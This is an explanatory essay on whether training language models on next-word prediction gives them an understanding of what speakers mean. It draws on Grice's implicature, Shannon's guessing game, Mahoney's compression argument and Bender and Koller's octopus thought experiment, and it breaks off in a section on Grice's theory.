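# Text prediction as a route to understanding what people mean

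## Next-word prediction, and what it is to understand a speaker

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began as language models, trained first on this one task over an enormous quantity of human writing. The correct answer is always available in training, because the next word of an existing document is already on the page. Nothing in the task refers to what the writer wanted, yet writers often ask, refuse, complain or fish for compliments in words that literally say something else. People were asking whether practice at continuing text should give a system a grasp of what people mean, beyond what their words say, before OpenAI's GPT series made text prediction famous. The answer depends a good deal on what one counts as understanding.

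### How a language model learns

Before training, developers cut the text into tokens, the units a model predicts, which are usually words or parts of words. Using only whole words would make the vocabulary unmanageably large and leave the model with no entry for words absent from its training text, while using single characters would turn every text into a very long sequence. Most developers therefore keep common words whole and split rarer ones. A popular method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The pieces need not make sense to a reader. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) mentions a common tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".

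The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. There may be millions of weights or more than a trillion, and they start at random values. The model takes the tokens so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The score, called the prediction loss, is the average of log2(1/P) over the text, where P is the probability the model gave to each actual token. The loss is measured in bits, and lower is better. A token given probability 1 adds nothing, a token given 1/2 adds one bit, and a token given 1/1024 adds ten.

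Take the sentence "I have an exam tomorrow", with one token per word and invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 1/4 | 2 |
| I | have | 1/8 | 3 |
| I have | an | 1/16 | 4 |
| I have an | exam | 1/32 | 5 |
| I have an exam | tomorrow | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 15 bits over five tokens, so the loss is 3 bits per token, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over eight tokens every time. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, 1/32,768. This is 1 divided by 2 to the power 15, which is why the total is 15 bits. Because two models may cut the same text into different tokens, researchers who compare them often divide the total by the number of bytes instead, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The sentence here has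 23 one-byte characters, so the result is about 0.65 bits per byte.

Suppose the weights change a little, so that the probability of "exam" rises from 1/32 to 1/8. That token then adds 3 bits instead of 5, and the loss falls from 3 to 2.6. Training consists of a huge number of such changes. For each batch of text, an algorithm works out which direction to move every weight to lower the loss, then moves them all slightly that way. A modern model goes through trillions of tokens like this. Nobody has to label the text, for example by marking a line as a refusal or a joke.

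Training on next-word prediction produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. To make an assistant, developers add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses. They often then train it on human preferences. Almost everyone who has felt that a model understood them was using a tuned model.

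### What a speaker means

Someone asks a friend, "Are you coming tonight?" and the friend replies, "I have an exam tomorrow." The reply's literal meaning, which is its meaning by the conventions of English, is that the friend has an exam the next day. It doesn't mention tonight, but the friend means no, and the asker will understand that. This is the speaker meaning, which is what a person intends to communicate by saying something on a given occasion.

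The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study this gap systematically, according to the *Implicature* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, and the hearer works it out from context. Grice's account of how hearers do this starts from the assumption that speakers are trying to cooperate. The encyclopedia gives an example much like the exam one. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work, which implies that she isn't going. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same words could have implied only that she was off to work. Barb could also have cancelled the implicature by adding that she might manage to leave early. In the same way, someone who says "I have an exam tomorrow, so just the one drink" is accepting the invitation.

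So the refusal depends on the conversation and isn't a fixed part of the sentence's meaning. Some implicatures are more closely tied to particular words. "Some athletes smoke" suggests in many conversations that not all of them do, and a program could often interpret it correctly by associating "some" with "not all". But if the question was whether the speaker knows that all athletes smoke, the same answer suggests that the speaker doesn't know. The difference matters for judging evidence about language models, because handling "some" correctly requires much less than handling the exam example correctly.

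Implicature is one part of communicative intent, what a person is trying to accomplish by sending a message, such as asking, refusing or seeking praise. Van Duijn and colleagues give the old example of a diner whose neighbour asks whether he could pass the salt. The diner replies that he could, understanding the literal question but missing the request.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how a mind produces a text. A person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention based on them, and acts on it. When the act is a message, the person intends to convey information that should lead others to act in ways that serve the person's desires. In the exam example, the friend believes the exam is tomorrow, wants to pass it and would rather not give offence, intends the asker to stop expecting company, and replies with five words. The asker has to infer the friend's beliefs, desires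 and intention from those words and the circumstances.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability behind this kind of reasoning, which is to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict from these what they will do. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, gives the everyday example of watching a woman rummage in her purse and concluding that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The term became current after 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in an article whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The role of this ability in understanding a speaker is easiest to see when the speaker is mistaken. Suppose the asker has just heard that tomorrow's exam is off, and the friend has not. "I have an exam tomorrow" is now false, but it still means no, because what the friend intends depends on what the friend believes. The asker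 would misread the reply by reasoning only from the facts. Keeping the friend's belief separate from the facts also lets the asker see that the next thing to do is tell the friend the exam is off.

### What counts as understanding

Keller and Eisenmann point out that understanding has no agreed definition. Arguments about whether machines have it are often about what the word means. A fairly modest definition is enough for the question of text prediction. A system understands what someone means if it can infer the person's intent, use that to predict what comes next or to answer, and still do both when the wording or situation changes.

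The requirement about change is important. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with two imaginary programs that output how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements, and the other computes it from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction. The table may score higher on a test that suits it, with 83% of its answers right against 76% for the formula. But only the formula still works for a time that is missing from the table.

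A system that had merely stored "exam tomorrow" as a polite no would resemble the table. One way to test for this is to change the excuse to "My mother's train gets in at six", which contains no familiar phrase. Another is to keep the reply but change the question to "Why are you still up?", so that the same five words give an explanation rather than a refusal. A high score on well-known examples is weak evidence of understanding until someone has also tested the system on variations like these.

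This defines understanding as an ability. What Chen and colleagues call model-based accounts define it instead by the structure inside the system. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defends such an account, on which a system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that current systems often meet this standard, though their understanding is fractured and only weakly unified compared with the ideal in science.

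If we define understanding as an ability, a model's internals still matter, because no set of tests covers every conversation. Researchers who can see how a model arrives at its answers have better grounds for predicting what it will do in an untested conversation. Under this definition, though, a finding about internals is only evidence of understanding, because a model might represent the friend's intent accurately internally and never use that representation.

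The definition also leaves consciousness aside. Chen and colleagues treat subjective experience as an extra requirement that one can add to either kind of account. Some people will want to add it, perhaps because they believe that nobody can understand a grieving person without having felt grief. They still don't need a theory of experience to determine whether a system has the ability.

### Three claims in one

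The thesis that text prediction leads to an understanding of what people mean combines three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. An ideal predictor of human text would have to track communicative intent.
2. Real training, on real text, produces models that track it.
3. The systems that developers make from these models act on the intent they have inferred.

The claim about an ideal predictor is mainly about human writing, so the argument for it can be judged without training a model. If people's intentions shape what they write, then information about those intentions should help to predict it, and a predictor with the lowest possible loss would have to use that information. *Language Models as Agent Models* gives the example of a text that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the training data will contain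 few such texts to copy. To continue the text plausibly, a model needs some way to predict what else a person with that belief would probably think.

Real training might fall short of the ideal even if the argument is sound. The loss is an average over all tokens, and many of them depend on grammar or topic and hardly at all on the speaker's purposes, such as "tomorrow" after "I have an exam". A model with limited data and weights could therefore reach a fairly low loss while still misreading hints and evasions. Bender and Koller (2020) raised a more radical doubt in *Climbing towards NLU*, arguing that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot, in principle, learn meaning. One could agree with them that text alone can't supply a grasp of intent and still hold that perfect prediction would require it.

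A cruder objection is that an aim as simple as predicting the next token can only produce simple processing. Keller and Eisenmann reply that survival and reproduction are simple aims too, yet animals evolved to defend territories and form social bonds because doing so served those aims. The comparison is fair, but it only removes a reason for thinking that training could not produce models that track intent. Whether training has done so is still a question for experiments.

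The claim about action needs separate evidence because a system can predict what another party will do and then fail to act on that prediction. In an experiment by Akata and others that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, played a repeated game in which two players do best by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. People usually end up taking turns. GPT-4 picked its own preferred option in every round, although it could predict the alternating pattern when the experimenters asked about it. It coordinated better when they explicitly prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

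Conversely, an assistant may respond well to what its users mean largely because of instruction tuning, in which people showed it what a helpful reply looks like. Its success would then support the claim about action but be much weaker evidence of what prediction alone had taught it. Experiments on base models test that more directly.

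## The argument that predicting text well requires understanding it

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon described a game in which people guess a text letter by letter, which he used to measure how predictable English is. His players drew on whatever they knew, from spelling to what people keep on desks. Later writers argued that a machine that predicted text as well as possible would have to know those things too.

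### Shannon's guessing game

The player guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space. After a wrong guess, the player learned the right character and went on to the next. In a passage about a reading lamp on a desk, one player guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, making most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

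In a second version, the player kept guessing each character until it was right, and Shannon wrote down how many guesses that took. The player got 79 of the 102 characters on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

Shannon pointed out that this list of numbers contains the whole passage. A twin who always makes the same guesses as the player could use the list to recover the text. If it begins 1, 1, 1, 5, the twin takes their first guess three times and then their fifth. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list can be encoded in much less space than the passage.

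Shannon used these numbers to calculate limits on the entropy of English, which is the average uncertainty per character, in bits, that remains even with the best possible prediction. He put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a player who has seen the previous 100 characters. For a guesser who thought all 27 characters equally likely, the uncertainty would be 4.76 bits. The lower limit is less certain than the upper one because Shannon proved it only for an ideal predictor and used rough calculations to apply it to people.

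### Why prediction and compression are the same problem

A computer can do exactly what the twin does, because it can run the same prediction program twice and get the same result. Any text predictor can therefore be used to compress text. The best code for a message with probability P is log2(1/P) bits long, which is also the amount that message adds to the prediction loss.

Arithmetic coding is a method that gets very close to this length. It divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible messages, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and then names a point inside the right stretch in binary digits. Suppose there are four possible replies to "Are you coming tonight?", with invented probabilities:

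| Reply | Probability | Stretch of the line | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 |
| Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 10 |
| Maybe | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 | 110 |
| I have an exam tomorrow | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 | 111 |

Likely replies have long stretches of the line, which take few binary digits to point to. For a longer text, the program narrows the stretch one token at a time. With the probabilities in the earlier loss table, "I" takes up a quarter of the line, "have" takes up an eighth of that quarter, and so on, until the full sentence "I have an exam tomorrow" has a stretch 1/32,768 long. Pointing to it takes about 15 digits, which matches the sentence's total loss of 15 bits. A receiving program that runs the same model can recover the words from the digits.

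So a model with a lower loss on a text also compresses that text better. People are very bad at this kind of compression, which can make its connection with intelligence look odd. Matt Mahoney explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that people do the hard part well, since they can tell at once that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". But no two people agree exactly on the probability of every sentence, and one person's estimates change from day to day, so nobody could reliably decode what someone else had encoded.

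### Mahoney's argument

Mahoney, a computer scientist, used this equivalence to connect prediction with the best-known test of machine intelligence. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney first published the argument in 1999 and set it out more fully in the *Rationale*, which dates from around 2006:

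1. What people say and write follows some probability distribution P over strings of text. Nobody can write P down, but people draw on it whenever they speak.
2. Suppose a machine can compute P(s) for every string s, including whole dialogues.
3. The judge asks a question q. For any possible answer a, the machine can compute the probability that a person would give it: P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer.
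4. The machine picks its answer at random according to these probabilities. Its answers then have the same distribution as a person's, and the judge has nothing to go on.

As an example of step 3, suppose that one conversation in a million begins with "Are you coming tonight?" and one in twenty million begins with that question followed by "I have an exam tomorrow". Dividing the second frequency by the first gives 1/20, so the machine should give the exam reply one time in twenty. The string can also be everything said so far, which keeps the machine's replies consistent, because people who have just mentioned an exam rarely then say that they left school years ago.

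The argument assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, so that both would answer any question in the same way. It also assumes that the judge can use P to assess answers, and so notices when an answer differs from the one he or she would have given. Mahoney claims that dropping either assumption makes the machine's task easier. If people differ, the judge expects some variation and may attribute the machine's odd answers to it. If the judge is poor at noticing unlikely answers, he or she will miss more of the machine's.

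In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney argued that ideal prediction is harder than the imitation game. A machine could win the game by always giving the most likely answer, because its answers would surprise the judge less, on average, than those of a real person, who sometimes says something unusual. But this machine would compress text poorly, since it would give no probability to the unusual things people say.

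The argument seems sound for an ideal machine. If the distribution is right for every string, it is also right for conversations that depend on what somebody meant. It must make "Good luck with it" more likely than "Great, see you at eight" after the exam reply, and must still do so when the excuse is a mother's train. If understanding is defined as an ability, such a machine would understand people almost by definition. But the argument assumes the machine already has P, without showing how it could get it. A table listing the probability of every string would meet that assumption. However, there are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 characters in Shannon's alphabet, so any machine that could actually exist would have to work out nearly all of its probabilities from something much more compact.

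Mahoney also cites a 2000 theorem by Marcus Hutter about an agent that seeks reward in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate. The agent acts optimally by assuming that the shortest program consistent with its observations so far controls the environment. Finding the shortest program that reproduces some data is the same as compressing the data as far as possible, so the theorem links optimal action to optimal compression. The theorem doesn't show that a good text compressor would act intelligently. Hutter's agent also pursues a reward, and no computer can find the shortest program in general. Hutter proved that a version with limits on time and memory is computable, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the programs it considers.

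Hutter later funded the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia, currently one gigabyte. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, because an entrant could otherwise hide a copy of the text in it. Mahoney said it was "not known" whether the benchmark would lead to AI, and that making a language model useful for some purpose was a separate problem from building one.

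### The detective novel

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. He gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the company's GTC conference in March 2023. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) confirms that they recorded the conversation the day after GPT-4 launched, and Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), includes the passage. Sutskever's example is a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody to reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is that person's name. Sutskever argued that a system that predicts this word well must have understood a good deal of the book.

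He had used the example before, on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (27 October 2022), and had made the general point in print in 2011 with James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton. On the podcast he called the link between prediction and understanding intuitive, but said that understanding is a nebulous concept. How well a network guesses the next word is easy to measure, he said, so researchers can improve that and hope that understanding improves with it. He gave Huang a reason why this should work. He said that text is a projection of the world, including people's hopes and motivations, and that a network that compresses text very well ends up representing the process that produced it.

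The murder mystery is a good example for the question of intent, because finding the murderer requires working out who wanted what, who knew what and who was lying. But a model may get the right answer without this reasoning. Many reviews and summaries name the culprit in a famous novel, and the model may have seen them in training. In a new novel, the conventions of the genre already make the obvious suspect less likely to be guilty. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding. A high success rate across many unpublished mysteries, including some that break the conventions, would be much stronger evidence.

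*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a version of the argument that is closer to ordinary conversation. It imagines a transcript in which a student asks an experienced physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before replying. Predicting the reply requires predicting what the professor knows and how the professor will interpret what the student meant.

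### Whether predicting is harder than writing

In both examples the predictor has to do something that the writer didn't. The novelist chose the murderer and had no need to deduce who it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, generalised this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was replying to the belief that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a predictor reads the product first and has to factorise it to get the next entry right. A predictor also has to foresee mistakes that people make without foreseeing them, and anticipate experimental results that scientists report after seeing them.

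Excuses work like this too. The friend with the exam can make one with very little thought and no theory of why people make excuses, but the reader has to infer the motive from the words.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models came to think as humans do. Commenters objected to both steps. One imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so the game is extremely hard in one sense, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random, which is no achievement. We can't judge how able an imperfect system is by how hard its task is to do perfectly, and every real model predicts text imperfectly.

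Another commenter argued that people also constantly predict what they will sense, a task that has no upper limit either, and that what matters is how a system uses its limited computing power. Random slips may be as unpredictable as lottery numbers and not worth trying to predict, while the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to go through the reasoning that leads to them. On this view, a predictor could end up thinking rather like a human after all. A related comment raised the question of whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write or *by* predicting it. A model that gets a better answer when it first writes out the steps a person would take is at least partly doing the second.

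In the discussion of the same post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky accepted that doing the human task perfectly needn't be easier than doing the predictor's task perfectly. He said he had only meant to deny that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. The objections don't refute that narrower claim, which Sutskever also defended on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It removes one reason to think that a text predictor could never understand writers better than they understand themselves, but it doesn't show how well any actual model understands them.

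### From an ideal predictor to a real one

Training favors anything that lowers a model's loss, and the easiest improvements have little to do with meaning. In Shannon's figures, counting how often each letter occurs lowers the entropy from 4.76 bits per character to 4.03. Counting pairs of letters lowers it to 3.32, and counting whole words lowers it to 2.14. Mahoney estimates that the true entropy of such text is about 1 bit per character. If that is right, a list of word frequencies, which contains no information about what anyone wants, achieves about 70% of the possible improvement from complete ignorance to ideal prediction.

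The murderer's name, by contrast, barely affects the score. Suppose a novel has half a million characters and a very good predictor needs about one bit for each. With ten equally likely suspects, solving the crime saves 3.3 bits out of 500,000, less than one part in 100,000. The real saving would be larger, because a predictor that had identified the murderer would also better predict the confession and the murderer's earlier lies, but spelling and grammar would still contribute far more. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, though, any further progress has to come from harder things, so the last small reductions in loss may matter most for understanding.

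Bender and Koller give two examples of BERT, an early language model from Google, relying on superficial patterns in wording. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow an argument. When Niven and Kao added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that certain telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer, its score fell to chance. McCoy and others found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by how much their wording overlapped. On examples designed to defeat this shortcut, it did much worse than chance. These results show that a good score can easily mislead, but not that a model learns nothing deeper from prediction itself, because BERT had been further trained on these particular tasks and the shortcuts lay in the tests rather than in English generally.

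Some early evidence supported the argument. In 1999 Mahoney ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, and on copies with neighbouring letters, words or phrases swapped. The swaps reduced compression more for the better programs, and he took this as a sign that they made more use of grammar and meaning. This is weak evidence that they used meaning, because swapping two phrases also breaks up the sequence of words at their edges. The best program still needed 1.86 bits per character, far above the 1.3 that people had reached. A later finding about a language model is stronger evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks its position in the line with a curved geometrical structure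 in its activations, and compares this with the length of the line by rotating the structure. The example shows that training on prediction can produce a procedure rather than a list of frequencies, although line breaks carry little meaning.

A model that predicts single tokens very well might still fail over a longer stretch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made an argument of this kind, which a LessWrong commenter set out. In training, the model predicts each token from text written by people, but when it writes, it predicts from more and more of its own text. A small mistake takes it slightly outside what it has learned, it treats the mistake as correct when predicting the next token, and the errors accumulate. The commenter's example was a chess commentary in which the model announces the capture of a queen that is still on the board, then suggests nonsensical moves. If each token had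 an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the text, 37% of texts would survive for 1,000 tokens, and fewer than 1% for 5,000.

Other commenters disputed the assumption that mistakes can't be undone. People also notice and fix mistakes in what they write, so a model trained on human text has many examples of corrections to follow. Today's assistants do produce very long pieces of working text, so the collapse isn't inevitable. But because their developers have trained them well beyond prediction, we can't infer from their success how a pure predictor would fare.

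Finally, compression contests did not produce today's models, which is surprising if compression is so close to intelligence. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* finds that after 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, and attributes this to its rules. Entrants get roughly one processor core and less than ten gigabytes of memory, and every byte of their program counts against their score. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text would have to compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its size, but the contest uses only one gigabyte.

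Mahoney chose a gigabyte because it is roughly the amount of language a person takes in over a lifetime, and because he feared that with much more text, programs would count how often phrases occur instead of learning rules. The most capable models, however, came from using enormous programs and far more text than anyone could read. In a related contest with looser limits, Fabrice Bellard's neural network, which used the same basic design as the GPT models, beat a leading traditional compressor. The prize's poor record is therefore much stronger evidence against small corpora and small programs than against prediction as a goal. It does show that the equivalence between prediction and compression was of little help in finding a method that works.

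### Whether text contains enough information

More data and larger models wouldn't help if the text didn't contain what a predictor needs. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument in this area in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. From outside, the room appears to understand Chinese, but Searle held that there is no understanding anywhere inside it. His argument is an objection to defining understanding as an ability. It gives no reason to expect a text predictor to misread anyone, since he allows that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, bears more directly on whether text contains what a predictor needs. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because each definition only leads to more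 Chinese words. Harnad argued that symbols must at some point connect with something other than symbols.

Bender and Koller used this to argue that a language model trained only on text has too little to learn meaning from. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as getting from the expression to the intent. A listener starts from the conventional meaning of the words, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. If someone says that a photographer "asked me to do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened, but training text contains only the words.

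They illustrate their argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can accurately predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

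As long as A only chats about her day, O may well pass as B, because such messages are mainly sociable and the replies need only be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are. It may have noticed that these words appear in the same sort of message as "mango" and "nails", and that B tended to answer those with praise, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O can't help, and the bear kills A before she can discover that O isn't B. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

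O lacks two things that the story doesn't separate. It has never seen a coconut, and it has read only two people's messages. Its ability to say something useful about bears might depend on how much it has read. A language model's training text includes survival manuals, hunters' memoirs and engineering textbooks that describe at length what sticks, ropes and bears do. Today's assistants answer the question about the bear with sensible advice. They don't test text prediction alone, because all of them have had further training and some have also learned from images. But the bear question is no longer an example of something that systems built on text prediction obviously can't do.

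Mahoney had considered the same worry years earlier. Sighted people learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person can answer a question about its colour after being told. He suggested that people can learn verbally anything that a purely verbal test can examine. Other knowledge, such as how to swim or recognise a face, may need experience, but no verbal test could check for it. The comparison with a blind person is imperfect, because a blind person learned to talk among other people, through touch, sound and shared activity, and a model has none of this. Sutskever's example avoids this problem because it concerns networks trained only on text, which place red closer to orange than to blue. He thought that models can learn visual facts from text, but slowly, and that they may need a vast number of words to learn what a person learns from a few glances.

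### What can be proved about learning from text

William Merrill and various co-authors have tried to replace the thought experiments with mathematics. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from computer programs. Programmers often include assertions that two expressions have the same value. These assertions are normally true, so they give a reader who can't run the program some evidence of what the code does. Ordinary statements of fact in English provide similar evidence.

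The researchers gave an imaginary learner unlimited access to such evidence. It could ask whether any two expressions were equal in any context. In a language where each expression has the same value everywhere, the learner can always work out the meanings with finitely many questions. If values may depend on context, it sometimes can't. Their example is a family of programs that print whether a number n is smaller than a secret number m. If the learner has tried every n up to a million and the answer was always yes, m may be a million and one, or it may be infinite. However many more yes answers the learner gets, m could still be finite or infinite.

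This is less damaging than it sounds, partly because success in the proof means making no errors in any of infinitely many contexts. The researchers mention in a note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find m quickly by repeatedly halving the range. They also observe that the result would still hold if the learner's questions revealed what speakers intended, so the obstacle is that finitely many examples never settle an unlimited number of cases. They don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder.

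Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that an ideal predictor's probabilities can be used to work out which sentences entail which, provided that the people who wrote the text had certain aims. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

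In the simplest case, speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe true. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of speaker, each with ten such sentences. Both believe "I have two cats" and "I have a cat", but only one believes "My cat is orange". The chance of hearing "I have two cats" twice in a row is 1/10 times 1/10, or 1/100. The chance of hearing it followed by "I have a cat" is also 1/100, because every speaker who believes the first believes the second. The chance of hearing it followed by "My cat is orange" is only 1/200, because only half the speakers believe both. So a sentence x entails y exactly when hearing x followed by y is as likely as hearing x twice, or P(xy) = P(xx).

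Real people don't talk like that, so the main theorem uses more realistic speakers, based on Grice's idea that people try to be informative without wasting words. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when P(xy)/P(x$) = P(yy)/P(y$), where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, this means that y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. The theorem is a precise form of the claim that an ideal predictor must pick up meaning. It also shows that the statistics of text carry information about what sentences mean because speakers have purposes.

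The researchers then worked out how much text the test would need if it relied on simple counting. Four-word sentences would require about 10^10 sentences of text, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about 10^17, ten million times as much. A real model has to generalise instead, and the researchers doubted that the models of the day estimated the probabilities of rare sentences well enough.

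Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs. Models that predicted text better generally did better at this too, and one model improved steadily during training. In theory, an entailed sentence should be unlikely to come next, because people avoid stating what they have already implied, but in the models it was usually more likely than other sentences.

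The researchers suspected that the theory was wrong about people, so they checked real text. Depending on the source, between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce about one such sentence in 100,000. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something, and the models had apparently learned this and other habits that the theory left out. This is decent evidence that prediction teaches something about literal meaning. It is weaker evidence that prediction teaches what a speaker is hinting at, since "I have an exam tomorrow" doesn't entail "I'm not coming".

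### What words refer to and what writers intend

Some philosophers reject the demand for grounding outright. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, maintain that ChatGPT already understands and uses language. This goes further than Potts, Icard and colleagues, who said in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) only that scepticism about future models might be premature. Cappelen and Dever draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on how other people use it, not only on what is in the speaker's head. People can talk about Plato, whom they never met, or about mountains in China they have never visited. A speaker can use the name "Gödel" to refer to the logician while being wrong about nearly everything he did. Bender and Koller point out that O couldn't pick out a coconut if shown one, and Cappelen and Dever answer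 that competent speakers don't have to meet this standard either. A model's words come from a huge body of writing by people in contact with the things they wrote about, and on an externalist view this may be enough to connect the model's words with those things.

I find no such help in their other argument, would be the sceptic's likely response, and with some reason.

That argument relies on users' impressions. Hundreds of millions of people, after billions of exchanges, think that ChatGPT understands their questions, and Cappelen and Dever hold that this outweighs anyone's reaction to a strange story about an octopus. But Bender and Koller note that people also formed attachments to ELIZA, a very simple chat program from the 1960s. Users' impressions are a reason to investigate whether ChatGPT understands them, but a sceptic won't accept those impressions as proof that it does.

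Even if externalism is right about coconuts, it leaves the question of intent open. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the dispute over grounding to the distinction between literal meaning and speaker meaning. It is possible to grasp either one without the other. A visitor with a phrasebook who invites a friend to dinner and hears "I have an exam tomorrow" may know what every word refers to and still wait for a yes or no. A system that has never had contact with an exam might predict that the visitor will now invite somebody else. Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of intent, but the coconuts and the rope in their story mostly test reference.

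Understanding what someone wants depends partly on knowing about the world. To see what A wants when the bear is after her, one has to know that bears are dangerous and that sticks can be sharpened. People write down a lot of this knowledge about how things relate to one another. They also write down what follows from an intention. A predictor that only has access to the telegraph cable never observes a coconut, but it does observe how people respond to a refusal. If someone refuses by saying "I have an exam tomorrow", the next message may be "Next week, then?" A predictor that treated the refusal as a remark about timetables would have little basis for expecting that response.

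## The argument that communication requires modelling other minds

Philosophers and linguists were asking how anybody gets from "I have an exam tomorrow" to "no" long before there were language models. The most influential answer is that hearers work out what is going on in the speaker's mind. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. The words of an utterance leave open much of what the speaker means.
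2. Hearers close this gap by inferring what the speaker intends to convey.
3. To infer what people intend, a hearer needs a model of what they believe and want.

If these claims are true, no person or program can understand what people mean without modelling their minds. Few people deny that there is a gap. They disagree much more about whether hearers close it by thinking about intentions, and about how much of a mind hearers have to model to do so.

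### Grice's theory

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) started from two ways one thing can mean another. Spots can mean measles, and three rings on a bus's bell can mean that it is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but the three rings still mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are empty seats. Grice thought that the second kind of meaning depends on somebody's intentions, and tried to say which ones.

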